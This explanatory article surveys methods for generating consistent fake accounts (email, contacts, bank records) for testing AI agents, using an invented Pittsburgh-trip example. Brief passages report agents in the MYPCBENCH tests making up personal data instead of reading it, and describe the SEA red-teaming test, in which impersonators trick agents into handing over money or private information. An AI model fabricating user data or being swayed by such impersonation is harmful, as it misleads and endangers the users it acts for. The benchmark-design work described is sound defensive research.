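# Generating Consistent Fake Email, Social Graphs and Transaction Records for Testing AI Agents

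## What a fake account has to contain

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as an email client, a browser or a banking app. It can log in to a bank and pay a bill as well as explain it. Researchers test agents in a *sandbox*, a closed computing environment that should prevent their actions from affecting anything outside it. The mail, contacts and payments in a sandbox usually sit in *fake accounts*, which belong to invented people. Fake accounts can also exist on real services.

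Some of these tests measure whether an agent is useful. Others are red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose, or tempting it, to learn how it fails before a real attacker does. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a red-teaming test of 320 tasks in which an attacker poses as someone the user trusts and tries to get money or private information out of the agent. More than 30 simulated apps share a single profile of the user, so the agent has something to check the attacker's claims against. On the Chinese tasks, attacks succeeded against every off-the-shelf model, at rates from 16.9% for GPT-6 to 84.3% for the small Qwen3-8B, and no model verified even a third of the claims that came up for checking.

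A finding like that depends on the accounts being consistent. If the user's sister had one name in the contact list and another in her emails, an agent that checked would find a contradiction whether or not the sender was lying, and its score would partly measure errors in the data.

### Why the account needs a past

The request "pay back whoever covered dinner" gives an agent no name, sum or date. The agent has to find the dinner, a friend who was there, a message about the bill and an earlier payment that shows where to send the money. In an empty account, every agent fails this task for the same reason, so the testers learn nothing. Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues write in *SentinelBench* (2026), a test of agents that wait for something to happen in an inbox or a calendar, that an email client with no emails or contacts "would make for a poor simulation".

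*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents depend on a user's history. The agents worked on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps and 3,051 past events, all belonging to one invented person. They received 130 requests that left something out, such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The history shows which restaurant is the usual one but not the time or the size of the party, so the agent should ask about those. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, scored 91.6% on carrying out the required operations but got everything right on only 47.7% of the tasks. Most of its mistakes were in choices that depended on knowing this particular user.

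This design requires each habit to show clearly in the records. Where the evidence for a habit was weak or mixed, Ning and colleagues revised the data until it was clear. The account must also leave out anything the agent is supposed to ask about. For example, if the agent should ask about the party size, no email can mention it.

How much history a fake account needs depends on what the test is studying. *Et Tu, Brute? (2026)*, a study of economic misalignment in personal agents, gives each *persona* (the structured description of an invented person) an inbox of ten emails containing details from which an agent can infer the person's traits. The mail app in SentinelBench comes with 260 emails. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) fills each simulated phone with 400,000 to 800,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of content, excluding files. One person can proofread ten emails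 in a few minutes, but nobody will proofread 800,000 tokens for every fake account. At that size, consistency between records has to come largely from how they are generated.

### One trip and the records it leaves

Teresa Volk is an invented 41-year-old dental hygienist in Columbus, Ohio. In October 2026 she spends a weekend in Pittsburgh with Owen Pratt, a friend since school. She pays for the hotel, and he drives and pays for dinner on Saturday. On Sunday morning the room has no hot water, and the hotel later refunds one of the two nights. Each generated record is called an *artifact*, and the weekend should leave seven in Teresa's accounts.

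| Artifact | Account | When | What it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking confirmation | Email | Thu 24 Sept, 20:14 | Brackett House, Pittsburgh, 16 to 18 October; two nights at $149 plus 14% tax, $339.72 |
| Card charge | Bank | Thu 24 Sept, 20:14 | Brackett House, $339.72 |
| Message to a friend | Texts | Thu 24 Sept, 20:31 | To Owen: "Hotel's booked, Fri and Sat. You're still driving, right?" |
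| Calendar block | Calendar | Fri 16 to Sun 18 Oct | "Pittsburgh with Owen" |
| Message about dinner | Texts | Sun 18 Oct, 19:02 | From Owen: "dinner was 92 with tip so 46 for you, no rush" |
| Refund notice | Email | Wed 21 Oct, 10:40 | Brackett House, one night with tax, $169.86 |
| Refund | Bank | Fri 23 Oct | Brackett House, $169.86 credited |

The facts behind the table are the *ground truth*, or what the data's makers have defined as true in the invented world. They determine which responses a grader should accept. For example, after this weekend, the correct response to "pay back whoever covered dinner" is one payment of $46 to Owen Pratt.

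The task also depends on older records, such as Owen's entry in the contacts and perhaps a July payment to him that shows which Owen Pratt in the payment app is the right one. Teresa's card must show no restaurant charge for Saturday evening, because one would make it look as if she had paid for dinner herself. A generator that adds random restaurant charges to make her statement look realistic could easily put one there.

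Even a simple record can require many details. In *SPIEval (2026)*, a benchmark with ten simulated phone apps, an accommodation record has nine required fields, including the check-in date, room type, cost and contact number, and a transaction has seven. A contact requires only a name and a phone number. The relationship is optional, so an agent may have to work out from the messages that a contact named Owen is a friend rather than, for example, a patient.

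### Five kinds of consistency

*Cross-account consistency* means that names, dates, amounts and relationships agree across all the accounts and apps that mention them. It can break in at least five ways, and Teresa's weekend includes an example of each.

Consistency of *identity* means that a person's name and address are the same in every record. If the hotel writes to "Theresa Volk" but her bank account is under "Teresa", a human reader would ignore the difference, while an agent watching for fraud might reasonably stop. Other cases are less clear. The main persona in SentinelBench, Chris Taylor, is a 29-year-old product associate in San Francisco, and the simulated academic search app lists him as a PhD candidate with 1,569 citations. One person could be both, but someone reading across his accounts would want an explanation.

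*Reference* requires that everyone and everything an artifact mentions exists, including hotels, shops and flights. A calendar entry that reads "Pittsburgh with Owen" fails this requirement if there is no Owen in the contacts. *AppWorld-UL (2026)* instructs agents that any friend or relative in a request is in the phone's contacts list. Under a rule like that, a missing contact makes the task impossible.

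Events must also be consistent in *time*. A reply must come after its message, and a refund after its charge. If Owen's "yep, picking you up at 4" is stamped 20:09 on 24 September, he has answered Teresa's question 22 minutes before she asked it. Wrong dates can change the correct answer to a task without looking odd. In some iPrefBench tasks the user's preference has changed, for instance from window seats over most of the history to aisle seats in recent months, and the agent should follow the recent choice. Shuffling the dates would remove the trend the agent needs to detect.

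*Amount* is the easiest rule to state, since the total on the receipt must equal the bank charge. A bank entry of $298.00 and an emailed total of $339.72 would mean that the generator had left the tax out of the bank entry. Such errors are especially harmful when the task is about discrepancies. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026), the simulated phone on which iPrefBench builds, asks the agent to find a food order, the matching bank charge and the receipt email, and to note any difference in price. The agent cannot tell whether a difference was planted for the task or introduced by mistake.

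The last is *relationship*, which means that the tone of a message has to fit the tie between the people. Imagine that Owen, after 25 years of friendship, had written "Dear Ms Volk, I am writing to follow up on the outstanding balance of $46.00." Every fact in that sentence is correct, but the tone is wrong for an old friend. A program can compare two amounts exactly, but judging whether a text sounds like an old friend takes a human or machine reader, and readers disagree. Some tasks also depend on the *social graph*, the network of who knows whom, with people as nodes and relationships as edges. In one example from *ARE (2025)*, Meta's platform for building simulated environments, the user asks the agent to get the family's streaming password from "my mom". In another, the user asks which city most of their friends live in, and any contact with at least one one-to-one chat counts as a friend.

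Real projects run into these faults. Jang and colleagues had human annotators carry out all 175 of their draft tasks by hand, and 44 needed corrections. Some included flight routes that did not exist or food names that did not match between apps. Others had grading criteria that no agent could have met, so bad data alone affected less than a quarter of the tasks. In ARE, Meta's team calls coherent data across all applications the "primary challenge" in filling its simulated phones. The team generated each app's contents after those of the apps it depends on, but acknowledged that it did not handle more complex dependencies.

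### Why random fields fail

Faker, a free Python package, returns a random made-up name, address or paragraph each time it is called. This is fine for filling an empty database or stress-testing storage, two of the uses its developers list. It is poorly suited to creating fake accounts because it generates each item independently of the others, and its default paragraphs are mock Latin.

The documentation for the JavaScript library Faker shows how even a single fake record can contradict itself. The first sample in its *Usage* guide generates the full name Rowan Nikolaus, then an email address for a Kassandra Haley. Further down, the developers warn that a record may combine the sex "female" with the first name "Bob". They recommend generating the sex first, using it to generate the first name, and then passing the first and last names to the function that makes the email address.

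That repairs only one record. The hotel's name appears in four artifacts from Teresa's weekend. If a library drew the name separately for each one from a list of 500 hotels, all four would match with a probability of 1 in 500³, or 1 in 125 million. So someone has to draw the name once and reuse it wherever it appears, and do the same for every date, sum and person, which puts most of the work outside the library.

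Fixing the random seed, the starting number from which a program computes its "random" choices, doesn't help either. It only makes each run repeat the same mismatches. Dates may not even repeat, because some of the JavaScript library's date functions count from the day the code runs unless the programmer sets a reference date. If the inbox is regenerated a week later, its dates can shift by a week while those in a hand-typed calendar stay the same.

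Selvam and Ghosh (2026), who present *ProfileFoundry*, a generator of synthetic people, conclude that independently generated fields are rarely consistent enough with each other and over time for controlled tests. Their program first decides who lives with whom and who works where, and only then uses libraries that generate fields independently to fill in individual values. Mimesis, a similar library, now lets one generated table refer to entries in another, which solves part of the problem of keeping references consistent but does not address tone.

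### AppWorld and the three views

AppWorld, which Trivedi and colleagues published in 2024, was an early attempt to give invented people linked accounts. According to *ProST (2025)*, a paper on training small models that uses AppWorld, it simulates nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Amazon, Venmo and Splitwise. Agents operate the apps through 457 APIs, which are commands that a program can call. The data for about 100 invented users takes up some 370,000 rows in 101 database tables. The 750 tasks come from 250 scenarios. *Position (2026)*, which also runs its experiments in AppWorld, gives the same numbers of apps, APIs, users and tasks. It adds that the users have relationships such as family and roommates, and that agents can act without spending real money or sending unwanted email. AppWorld-UL extended the benchmark in 2026, and Froger and colleagues describe their simulated phone as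 similar in spirit to AppWorld.

Since then, fake accounts have come to cover longer periods in more detail, and there are now three views on where their data should come from. The first is that a language model should write the whole life from a *backstory*, the sequence of life events given to a persona, much as *P-ContextBench (2026)* expands a census-based profile through an interview of more than 100 questions and then invents a matching circle of close contacts. The second is that a program should fix every name, date and amount before a model writes any text. *MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach, using a program to fill a whole desktop from one written specification. The third is that testers should start from real mail, records or accounts and alter them as needed for privacy, since real lives already have the texture that the other two approaches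 try to imitate.

Views differ first on whether the story, the program's tables or what really happened to someone should count as the ground truth when two artifacts disagree. Narrower questions include whether a language model can keep years of payments adding up, and whether the social graph should exist before the first message or grow out of the messages. Another is how much *clutter*, meaning newsletters, spam and other records that no task needs, an inbox requires to look real. Invented data might also trigger *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Using real records means weighing the risk to real people against any realism the records add.

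## A language model writes the whole life from a backstory

One way to make a fake person's life consistent is to have a single language model write all of it. The model expands a short description of the person into a backstory, then writes the emails, messages and calendar entries that such a life would leave behind. Any email that contradicts the backstory counts as an error.

The main argument for this approach is that language models have learned roughly how lives go from huge amounts of human writing. Nobody has to write a rule that a conference leads to a flight and a flight to a boarding pass, because the model can supply that sequence. It can also supply typical events for a plumber or a retired teacher, whereas a team that writes rules by hand gets only the kinds of event it thought of. Because the people are invented, nobody has to hand over a real inbox.

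Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, presented Concordia, a Google DeepMind library for simulating people with language models. They started from a theory that people act by asking what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. They hypothesized that a model trained on so much human culture could answer these questions fairly realistically, given the person's history. Concordia therefore has the model write a backstory from a few facts and traits, then a series of formative memories at different ages.

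Concordia's simulated people could also use phones. In one example, Alice wants to arrange a meeting with Bob. The model picks an app and one of its functions and fills in the details, and the program runs the function. The simulation can then store the meeting as calendar data as well as describe it in the story. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggested generating synthetic activity logs this way because users are reluctant to give personal data to a service that doesn't yet benefit them. They cautioned that this would work only if the model captured realistic behaviour, and they had not yet checked whether the simulated people showed the traits in their descriptions.

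### From census data to a boarding pass

*PersonaTrace* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a full version of the method and includes many of its prompts. The team, from Apple and Harvard, used Gemini 1.5 Pro for every role in the process and changed only the instructions.

A program first draws basic attributes such as age and gender from distributions that match the Census Bureau's 2022 American Community Survey, which keeps the mix of invented people plausible. The model then turns each set of attributes into a persona, following a prompt to imagine writing a novel about modern life and to develop the protagonist. The persona must include relatives with their ages and occupations, the names of five friends and eight coworkers, a typical weekday and weekend, and holiday and vacation habits.

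The next step is to assemble events for each persona. The team had already built a store of everyday events by asking the model what might happen to the people in PersonaHub, a large collection of short persona descriptions. For each new persona, the program takes the 30 stored events most similar to the profile and another 30 at random, and the model invents 40 more from the profile. The random events add variety that the profile might not suggest. The model then adapts the stored events to fit the person. For a computer science PhD student, a conference on developmental biology becomes a conference on AI for science.

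The model expands each of these 100 seeds into a tree of smaller events. The conference leads to "prepare poster" and "book flights", and booking flights leads to a booking confirmation, a membership update and a boarding pass. Expansion stops when the model has nothing left to split or when the persona's trees together exceed 300 events, which allows an average of about two sub-events per seed. The model also reviews the expanded events and revises any that don't fit. In one example, it detects a conflict between the visit time on an insurance claim and the doctor's appointment.

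Each event is a structured record with a title, a description, a frequency, a place, start and end times, and the other participants. The prompt allows only participants whose names appear in the profile. If the model follows this rule, a calendar entry won't include a colleague who doesn't exist.

Finally, the model writes an artifact for each event. For an email, it first outlines the message and then writes it in full, with addresses, a send time, a subject and a body. Three critics, which are the same model with different instructions, check the draft for consistency with the event and persona, for realism and for fluency. In this *generator-critic loop*, the model revises the draft and the critics check it again until it passes or reaches a maximum number of rounds.

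The boarding pass may show a different flight number from the confirmation. The standard event fields don't include a flight number, a fare or a booking reference, and the outline prompt bans placeholders and tells the model to use real data from the event or "reasonable, context-based values". So unless the event's description includes the flight number, the model has to invent one for the confirmation and again for the boarding pass. Both events come out of the same expansion step, so the model could write the same number into both descriptions, but the printed prompts don't require it.

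### How well it prepares a model for real mail

To test the data, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 4,000 PersonaTrace examples. They did the same with several other synthetic datasets, then tested each model on text written by people. One task was to sort emails into eight categories, such as professional, financial or spam. The table gives the accuracy with no fine-tuning, with PersonaTrace, and with its closest competitor, FinePersonas-Email, a set of synthetic exchanges between pairs of personas.

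| Test emails | No fine-tuning | FinePersonas-Email | PersonaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron employees | 27.4% | 59.1% | 61.0% |
| W3C public mailing lists | 0.1% | 54.0% | 53.1% |
| Phishing and fraud | 8.2% | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| Private inboxes | 0.11% | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| Private inboxes without spam | 0.25% | 0.20% | 0.51% |

On the three public collections, models fine-tuned on PersonaTrace did much better than models with no fine-tuning and about as well as those fine-tuned on FinePersonas-Email. Their lead was clearer in answering questions about an email, where their answers had the most word overlap with the reference answers on all five test sets. When picking the next message in a conversation from ten candidates, they were right only 9% to 12% of the time, which is about what guessing would achieve, and models fine-tuned on the other datasets did no better.

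No training set produced an accuracy above 0.51% on the private inboxes, although random guessing among eight categories would be right 12.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons: a weaker internal model had supplied the labels treated as correct, and the emails were full of links and other material that isn't ordinary language. The emails did differ from the training data, averaging nearly 14 links each, compared with one for every four PersonaTrace emails. But difficulty alone can hardly explain accuracy so far below chance. A mismatch in the labels or in the format of the answers seems more likely.

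That is unfortunate, because the private mail was the most relevant test. The Enron emails date from around 2001 and the W3C lists come from a 2004 crawl, so neither looks much like the inbox of someone who would use an AI agent today. In another encouraging result, Wang and colleagues trained a retrieval model on PersonaTrace for an online product, and the share of relevant items among its top ten results rose by seven percentage points.

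The best evidence that a model supplies useful variety is a comparison with hand-written rules. The team replaced the generated events with a fixed list of types, such as appointments, bills and online shopping, and replaced the generated text with templates. Average accuracy at sorting email fell from 27.3% to 0.6%. Because the comparison changed both the events and the text, we can't tell which mattered more. The rule-based version was also fairly basic, and a program that set the facts and then had a model write the text might have done much better.

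A bigger limitation for agent testing is that every task used a single email or conversation, so a dataset in which boarding passes contradicted booking confirmations could have scored just as well. The results are evidence about variety and style, but not about consistency across accounts. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to steer the generated events towards a chosen topic, which is a drawback for a tester who needs a particular message, such as Owen's text to Teresa about the cost of dinner.

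### Filling a phone one app at a time

Meta took a similar approach to its simulated phones but paid more attention to how the apps fit together. In *ARE*, Froger and colleagues started each phone from a PersonaHub description. They used Llama 3.3 70B to infer a plausible location and generate contacts, each with their own persona. One of these contacts then became the phone's owner. One example is Helena Mueller, a 43-year-old marketing manager in Berlin. Other phones centre on a retired French physics professor and a Chinese professional athlete.

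The program generates the contacts first because most of the other apps depend on them. To write a chat, it chooses some contacts, gives the model their personas and asks for at least ten messages. To write an incoming email, it picks the sender from the contact list. It checks calendar entries that mention other people against the same list. Past taxi rides have to fit the area where the owner lives. If two apps conflict, the one generated earlier takes priority, so contacts override emails.

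The calendar needs continuity as well as the right names, so the model writes it one week at a time. It receives the owner's persona and a summary of the previous week, writes the current week's events, and summarises them for the next round. It can repeat this to cover several months. Some of the other content comes from public sources rather than a model. The shopping app uses 500 products from a public Amazon dataset, and the files include Wikipedia material and public images.

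This design makes it likely that everyone in an email exists in the contacts. Froger and colleagues list three kinds of consistency that it doesn't handle:

- **Message times and the calendar.** Helena could text a friend from her sofa during an hour when her calendar has her in a client meeting. The main text of the paper gives events matching calendar availability as an example of consistency between apps, but the appendix makes clear that message times do not take the calendar into account.
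- **Relationships across channels.** The model writes emails from the personas of the two people involved, without their earlier chats. A contact could be a close friend in one app and a polite stranger in the other.
- **Photos.** A message can mention a photo that isn't on the phone. This is hard to avoid, because all the phones share one set of files, and the team kept personal information out of the files it added. A picture of Helena's own birthday party couldn't be among them.

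So looking up existing contacts mostly solves the problem of missing people. It helps less with time and relationships, because a later app would need the contents of earlier records as well as the names in them.

### One cast for ten apps

In SentinelBench, Maldaner and colleagues created more of the shared information before filling any app. They used models to generate 100 personas and 201 entities, such as companies, bands, video channels and news outlets. All ten apps use these personas and entities. A model then wrote the emails, chat messages, posts and calendar events with the relevant profile in its prompt.

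Each persona keeps the same identifier through every stage of generation, so it has the same face, biography and interests in the team chat, the photo app and the professional network. The names and photos are synthetic, so the team could release the data without exposing anyone.

The identifier can't ensure that the details the apps add to a persona are consistent. Chris Taylor, for example, oddly has both an office job and a PhD candidacy because of the extra details in his profile for each app. This matters little in SentinelBench, because each task takes place in a single app. It would matter more if an agent had to use one account to verify a claim about another.

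Generated text can also spoil a task without contradicting anything. In one SentinelBench task, the agent had to alert the user to any message about failures in a site's payment-processing system. Some background messages, meant to be irrelevant, discussed errors on the site's checkout page, which a reasonable agent could take as a sign of payment failures. The SentinelBench team noticed the ambiguity and replaced the messages, which a consistency checker would not have flagged.

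### Contradictions between distant records

The main objection to this view is that a critic usually sees one artifact at a time. In PersonaTrace, the critics are supposed to compare each draft with its event and the persona, but the email review prompt printed in the paper contains only the email. Either way, they don't see the rest of the inbox.

Suppose an email from March says Teresa's sister is expecting a baby in September, and a text from June says the baby is already crawling. Each message is realistic and fits a persona with a sister, so a critic that reviewed them separately wouldn't find the problem, however many rounds it ran. Checking every pair quickly becomes impractical, since an account with 1,000 records has 499,500 pairs. Wang and colleagues describe their artifacts as globally consistent with the persona's life, but none of their tests checks the facts in one record against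 those in another.

Defenders of the approach can reply that the model should see more of the past while it writes. In *LifeBench* (2026), Cheng, Wang and colleagues at Nanjing University and Huawei built a year of life for each of ten invented people this way. A model first chose up to ten storylines for each person and arranged them into an outline of the year. It then broke the outline into events that each last less than a day.

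To write a particular day, the model receives summaries of the current and previous months, full records of the last seven days, and the three past activities most relevant to what it has planned. In a second role, it checks the plan for clashing times, impossible journeys and conflicts with established facts, using a map service for travel times. It then returns to its first role to revise the day, and generates the texts, calls, photos and calendar entries only after that.

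This should catch many contradictions that a critic that sees only one email would miss. In the June example, a search for past activities involving Teresa's sister might find the pregnancy. But retrieval can miss it, especially if the day's plan is about something else and the baby comes up only in passing.

Writing a year of days in order took about 40 hours per person, so Cheng and colleagues generated two-week periods in parallel, which cut the time to about two hours. They assumed that days in different periods were independent once the outline was fixed. The model no longer had full access to the detailed activities of earlier periods, so the team gave it planned events from the outline instead. A fact that the model made up for a day in March might therefore be unavailable when it wrote a day in June.

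Human reviewers examined one month of entries for five of the personas and judged between 96.2% and 100% of the entries reasonable. Most of the remaining faults were repeated events or missing steps. An automatic check of whether events matched the personas' relationships gave a lower score, 0.83 out of 1. However, reviewers who see only one month can't find a contradiction between March and June, the kind of error the objection is about.

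A stronger solution is to give the generators a shared record of the facts. *Opal* (2026), a paper on private memory for personal AI, criticises earlier generators for lacking realistic arrival times or links between different kinds of record. Its own generator times records with a Hawkes process, a random process in which one event makes others more likely soon afterwards, so messages and emails arrive in bursts. The separate generators for meetings, emails and documents all receive the same data about a shared scenario. A meeting transcript, the follow-up email and a later revision of a document can then agree without the model having to find and reread the earlier records.

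Concordia had a version of this in 2023. Its "Game Master", the part of the program that runs the simulated world, could track a quantity such as a person's money and stop them from spending more than they had. Both designs store some facts outside the model's prose, where other parts of the program can use them. As a team stores more facts this way, fewer depend on the backstory, and the method comes closer to one in which a program determines what happened and a model describes it.

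## A program fixes the facts and the model writes only the prose

On the second view, a program sets the price of Teresa's hotel at $339.72 before any text exists. The program copies that figure into the bank entry and into the prompt for the language model that writes the confirmation email. The model chooses only the wording. If the email's total differs from the program's figure, the email is wrong.

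The advantage of this approach is that it doesn't depend on critics to find contradictions. Two records that take a fact from the same place should agree on it. PersonaTrace's model may have to invent a flight number twice, but here a single field would hold the number, and both the booking confirmation and the boarding pass would use it.

### How OrgForge divides the work

*OrgForge* (Flynt, 2026) describes an open-source simulator of a software company. It produces the chat threads, tickets, wiki pages, code reviews and emails that the company's staff would write over a chosen number of days. Flynt built it to test systems that answer questions by searching a company's documents. He gives an example of what goes wrong without it: an engineer writes in a chat that a service has been down since 3 a.m., but the ticket for the same outage lists the start time as 9.

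The simulator keeps a *state*, which holds everything that can change: the health of the company's systems on a scale from 0 to 100, the team's morale, the open tickets and each employee's stress. At the start of each simulated day, language models called *planners*, one per department, receive the state and the past week's events and propose what their department will do. Engineering plans first, and the other departments plan around it. The planners return their proposals as data with named fields, so ordinary code can check them.

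That code is the *validator*, which applies five rules:

- Everyone in the proposal must be on the staff list or the list of outside contacts. This keeps out colleagues who don't exist.
- The event must be of a known type, or at least produce a known kind of document.
- It must suit the state of the company. The validator blocks a team celebration when system health is below 40.
- Some events need a gap since the last one of their kind, such as nine days between retrospectives.
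- The planners can schedule something to lift morale only when morale is low.

When an event goes ahead, the program adds an entry to the *event log*, the machine-readable list of what happened in the invented world, with times and participants. A model writes the message or ticket only after that, with the facts from the entry in its prompt. Models can read the log but can't write to it, and the program updates facts from structured fields, never from prose. So if a model gets the start of the outage wrong in a ticket, the log still has 3 a.m., and the prompt for the next document includes the right time.

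The one exception is that the tone of generated chat messages can affect the simulation. A sentiment scorer rates the messages, and a very negative one can raise its author's stress by up to 5 points out of 100. An employee whose stress passes 80 loses two of their six working hours, so a bad-tempered message can delay a ticket. Names, dates and amounts in the messages don't feed back into the simulation this way.

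OrgForge also covers how relationships strengthen and fade, how an outage leads to a credit on a customer's invoice, and how small talk and unanswered emails get into the record.

The consistency that Flynt calls an "architectural guarantee" covers the log and the fields that the program copies from it, but not the sentences the model writes. Suppose the log has Teresa owing Owen $46 for dinner and the model writes his text as "dinner was 96 with tip so 48 for you". The log is still correct, so later records won't repeat the mistake, but an agent that reads the text will pay $48. Someone still has to check that each text contains the facts the model was given. This is much easier than looking for contradictions across a whole inbox, because the checker only has to compare one message with a short list of facts.

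### A clock for each person

In early versions of OrgForge, the program drew each timestamp independently at random. Two times drawn this way from the same evening are in the wrong order half the time, and a thread of four messages is in the right order only one time in 24. An alert could be timestamped later than the chat thread responding to it, and one engineer could be doing two things at once.

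OrgForge now keeps a clock for each person that marks how far into the day that person's records reach. Work that someone does alone moves only their clock. For an exchange, the program sets the clocks of everyone involved to the latest time on any of them, then moves those clocks forward together.

On the evening Teresa books the hotel, she texts Owen at 20:31. Owen's last record is from 20:05. He wants his sister Nell to feed his cat that weekend, and Nell is at choir practice until 20:50.

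| Step | Teresa's clock | Owen's clock | Nell's clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teresa sends her text | 20:31 | 20:05 | 20:50 |
| The program moves Owen to Teresa's time | 20:31 | 20:31 | 20:50 |
| Owen replies four minutes later | 20:35 | 20:35 | 20:50 |
| The program moves Owen to Nell's time | 20:35 | 20:50 | 20:50 |
| Owen asks Nell about the cat two minutes later | 20:35 | 20:52 | 20:52 |

Owen's "yep, picking you up at 4" is now stamped 20:35 and can't end up at 20:09. Teresa takes no part in the conversation about the cat, so her clock doesn't advance and her next record can overlap with that conversation. The rule is stricter than text messages require, since a real Owen could have written to Nell at 20:36 and waited for choir practice to finish.

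The clocks also limit what goes into the prompts. When the model writes a message for 10:00, it receives only the events up to 10:00, so the message doesn't mention something that happens that afternoon.

### Ten incidents, written three ways

Flynt tested whether OrgForge improves on a language model working from a short description. In the first arm, OrgForge produced its usual set of documents for ten incidents. In the second, a model wrote five documents about each incident from a short description, and each prompt included the documents it had already written. In the third, the model wrote each of the five separately, from the description alone.

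| | OrgForge | Written in a chain | Written separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on people, components and ticket numbers | 0.992 | 0.850 | 0.647 |
| Fidelity to the facts | 0.996 | 0.540 | 0.532 |
| Average documents per incident | 19.5 | 5 | 5 |

Showing the model what it had already written made its documents much more consistent with one another, but hardly any more accurate. Flynt calls this *consistent hallucination*. If the first document invents a cause for the outage, the later ones repeat it, and a reader who compares them finds no contradiction.

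Suppose the first record of the Pittsburgh dinner gives Teresa's share as $64, every later record copies it, and the answer key says $46. An agent that reads the records correctly and pays Owen $64 will fail the test. The testers could accept $64 as correct by taking the answer key from the finished records, but then a person or another model would have to extract the key from prose, which they could misread. A program that already holds the facts in a table can compute the key.

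The comparison is less even than the table suggests because the agreement scores measure different things. For OrgForge, Flynt checked how many of the people, components and ticket numbers in the documents matched the log. For the other two arms, he measured the overlap between pairs of documents. If one message mentioned only Owen and another only Teresa, both would fully match a log containing both people, but their overlap would be zero. Flynt argues that OrgForge had the harder task because its 20 documents make far more pairs than five, but he didn't score OrgForge's documents in pairs, so the number of pairs is irrelevant.

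Flynt also scored fidelity against different sources, comparing OrgForge's documents with the log entry for the incident and the others with their brief. Part of the score is the share of expected names and identifiers that appear in the text, so a document loses points for leaving one out even if it contradicts nothing. He breaks the score into its parts only for OrgForge, so we can't tell how much of the 0.46 gap comes from invention and how much from omission. In an earlier version of the paper, he planned a more direct test that would have settled the question, a count of contradictory times, people and ticket statuses.

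The measure also counts any number within 15% of the true value as a match, so a bank entry that left out the 14% hotel tax would pass.

Flynt designed the system, the measures and the rival methods, and ten incidents is a small sample. The most useful addition would be a test of a model that received the complete list of facts with every prompt but had no simulated company behind it. If that model also scored 0.99, the list would explain the consistency, and a tester could get consistent documents without planners or stress scores. The comparison between the chain and the separate documents is more trustworthy, because both used the same brief, number of documents and measures. But the uncertainty on each fidelity score is about 0.06 or 0.07, so chaining could have brought a modest improvement that ten incidents were too few to show.

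A fixed log also lets one run produce both the records and their labels, an advantage that doesn't depend on this experiment. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) uses the simulator to test whether models can detect employees who leak or steal data. Over 51 simulated days, the program adds suspicious behaviour by three employees and notes in a separate file which records belong to it (106 of 2,904). In one scenario, an attacker phones an employee and then logs in under that employee's name. The label file identifies the account holder as the victim, which a reader could easily get wrong from the login records alone. Flynt contrasts this with Chimera, a simulator in which language models plan the behaviour as well as write the records. He credits Chimera with a wider range of attacks, but its consistency depends on how well the models avoid contradicting themselves.

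### A television character's computer

OrgForge and its offshoot simulate offices. The MYPCBENCH benchmark applies the approach to a single person's private life, filling a desktop from one written specification. Its persona is Michael Scott, the regional manager of a paper company in the American sitcom *The Office*.

Jang and colleagues describe Michael in one JSON file with sixteen sections, including ones on his contacts, finances, routines, trips and taxes. Small programs called seeders read the file and fill 17 web apps, the browser history and the desktop folders. The resulting data includes 2,398 emails, 679 calendar events and 1,812 bank transactions.

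One section of the file lists events that affect several apps. An entry for 28 March 2026 describes a romantic dinner at Cooper's Seafood House at 7:30 p.m. One seeder uses the entry to write the table reservation and the bank charge, while others add the calendar block and a chat in which Michael asks a colleague whether to bring flowers. The browser history also gets searches such as "how to be charming at dinner wikihow". Each seeder starts from the same entry, so none has to look up what the others wrote.

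A trip to Philadelphia leaves a longer trail:

- a booking in the accommodation app
- two charges at the bank
- a block in the calendar
- two boarding passes
- browsing history for a hotel
- three emails in the travel folder
- chat messages that mention the trip.

The apps also stay consistent after the agent starts work. If it orders food, the delivery app posts a charge to the bank and sends a confirmation to the inbox. Without such links, records that were consistent at the start would conflict after the agent's first purchase, and an agent that checked the bank to confirm its order would find no charge.

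Some tasks need a deliberate contradiction to test whether the agent reads more than one source. MYPCBENCH lists these contradictions in a separate section of the persona file, so anyone who finds a mismatch can check whether it was intentional.

Basing the persona on a television character saved work because coding agents could draw on years of episodes for Michael's friends, colleagues and habits. So a language model still did much of the inventing, but before the facts were fixed. Using a fictional character also avoids exposing a real person's private data, but Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark therefore can't show how agents behave around truly sensitive data. They also note that a single persona can't show whether the results hold for other kinds of people.

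The agents under test were probably trained on text about *The Office* too. They may be able to name Michael's colleagues without opening his contacts, and their answers could differ from what is in the file. This won't help much with most tasks, which depend on details found only in the dataset, such as what he usually tips on food deliveries. Of the 884 failures that the team sorted by type, 31 involved an agent making up personal data instead of reading it. The team doesn't report whether any of the made-up details came from the show. Using an invented person like Teresa would rule out the show as a source.

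The tasks that depend most on linked records were the hardest. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the original tests, fully solved 66% of tasks in a single app but only 36% of those involving seven or more apps. Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to make mistakes of any kind, so the drop can't be attributed to the difficulty of connecting records alone. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 55.4% overall. In July, Yutori's *MyPCBench Leaderboard* (2026) ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first at 62.0%.

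### One company, seen through 66 products

MYPCBENCH writes its linked records once and stores them in each app. *Generating a Consistent Enterprise with Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Zavida and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that rebuilds the entire world for every app. The team works at Eon, which offers the generator as a hosted service.

The user chooses an industry, a company size, a business model, a set of applications and a random seed. The program uses these values to generate an *entity graph*, a single object that contains every employee, customer, sale, support ticket and phone call in an invented company. It creates employees first, then customers, then the sales, tickets and calls between them, so a support ticket always comes from a contact at an existing customer.

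Simulators of 66 business products, such as Slack and Salesforce, each rebuild this graph from the same five values and then show only the data the real product would hold. For example, a recorded sales call appears in the call system with its full transcript, and in Salesforce as an activity attached to a customer and a deal. Both records have the same time and participants, although the simulators never exchange data.

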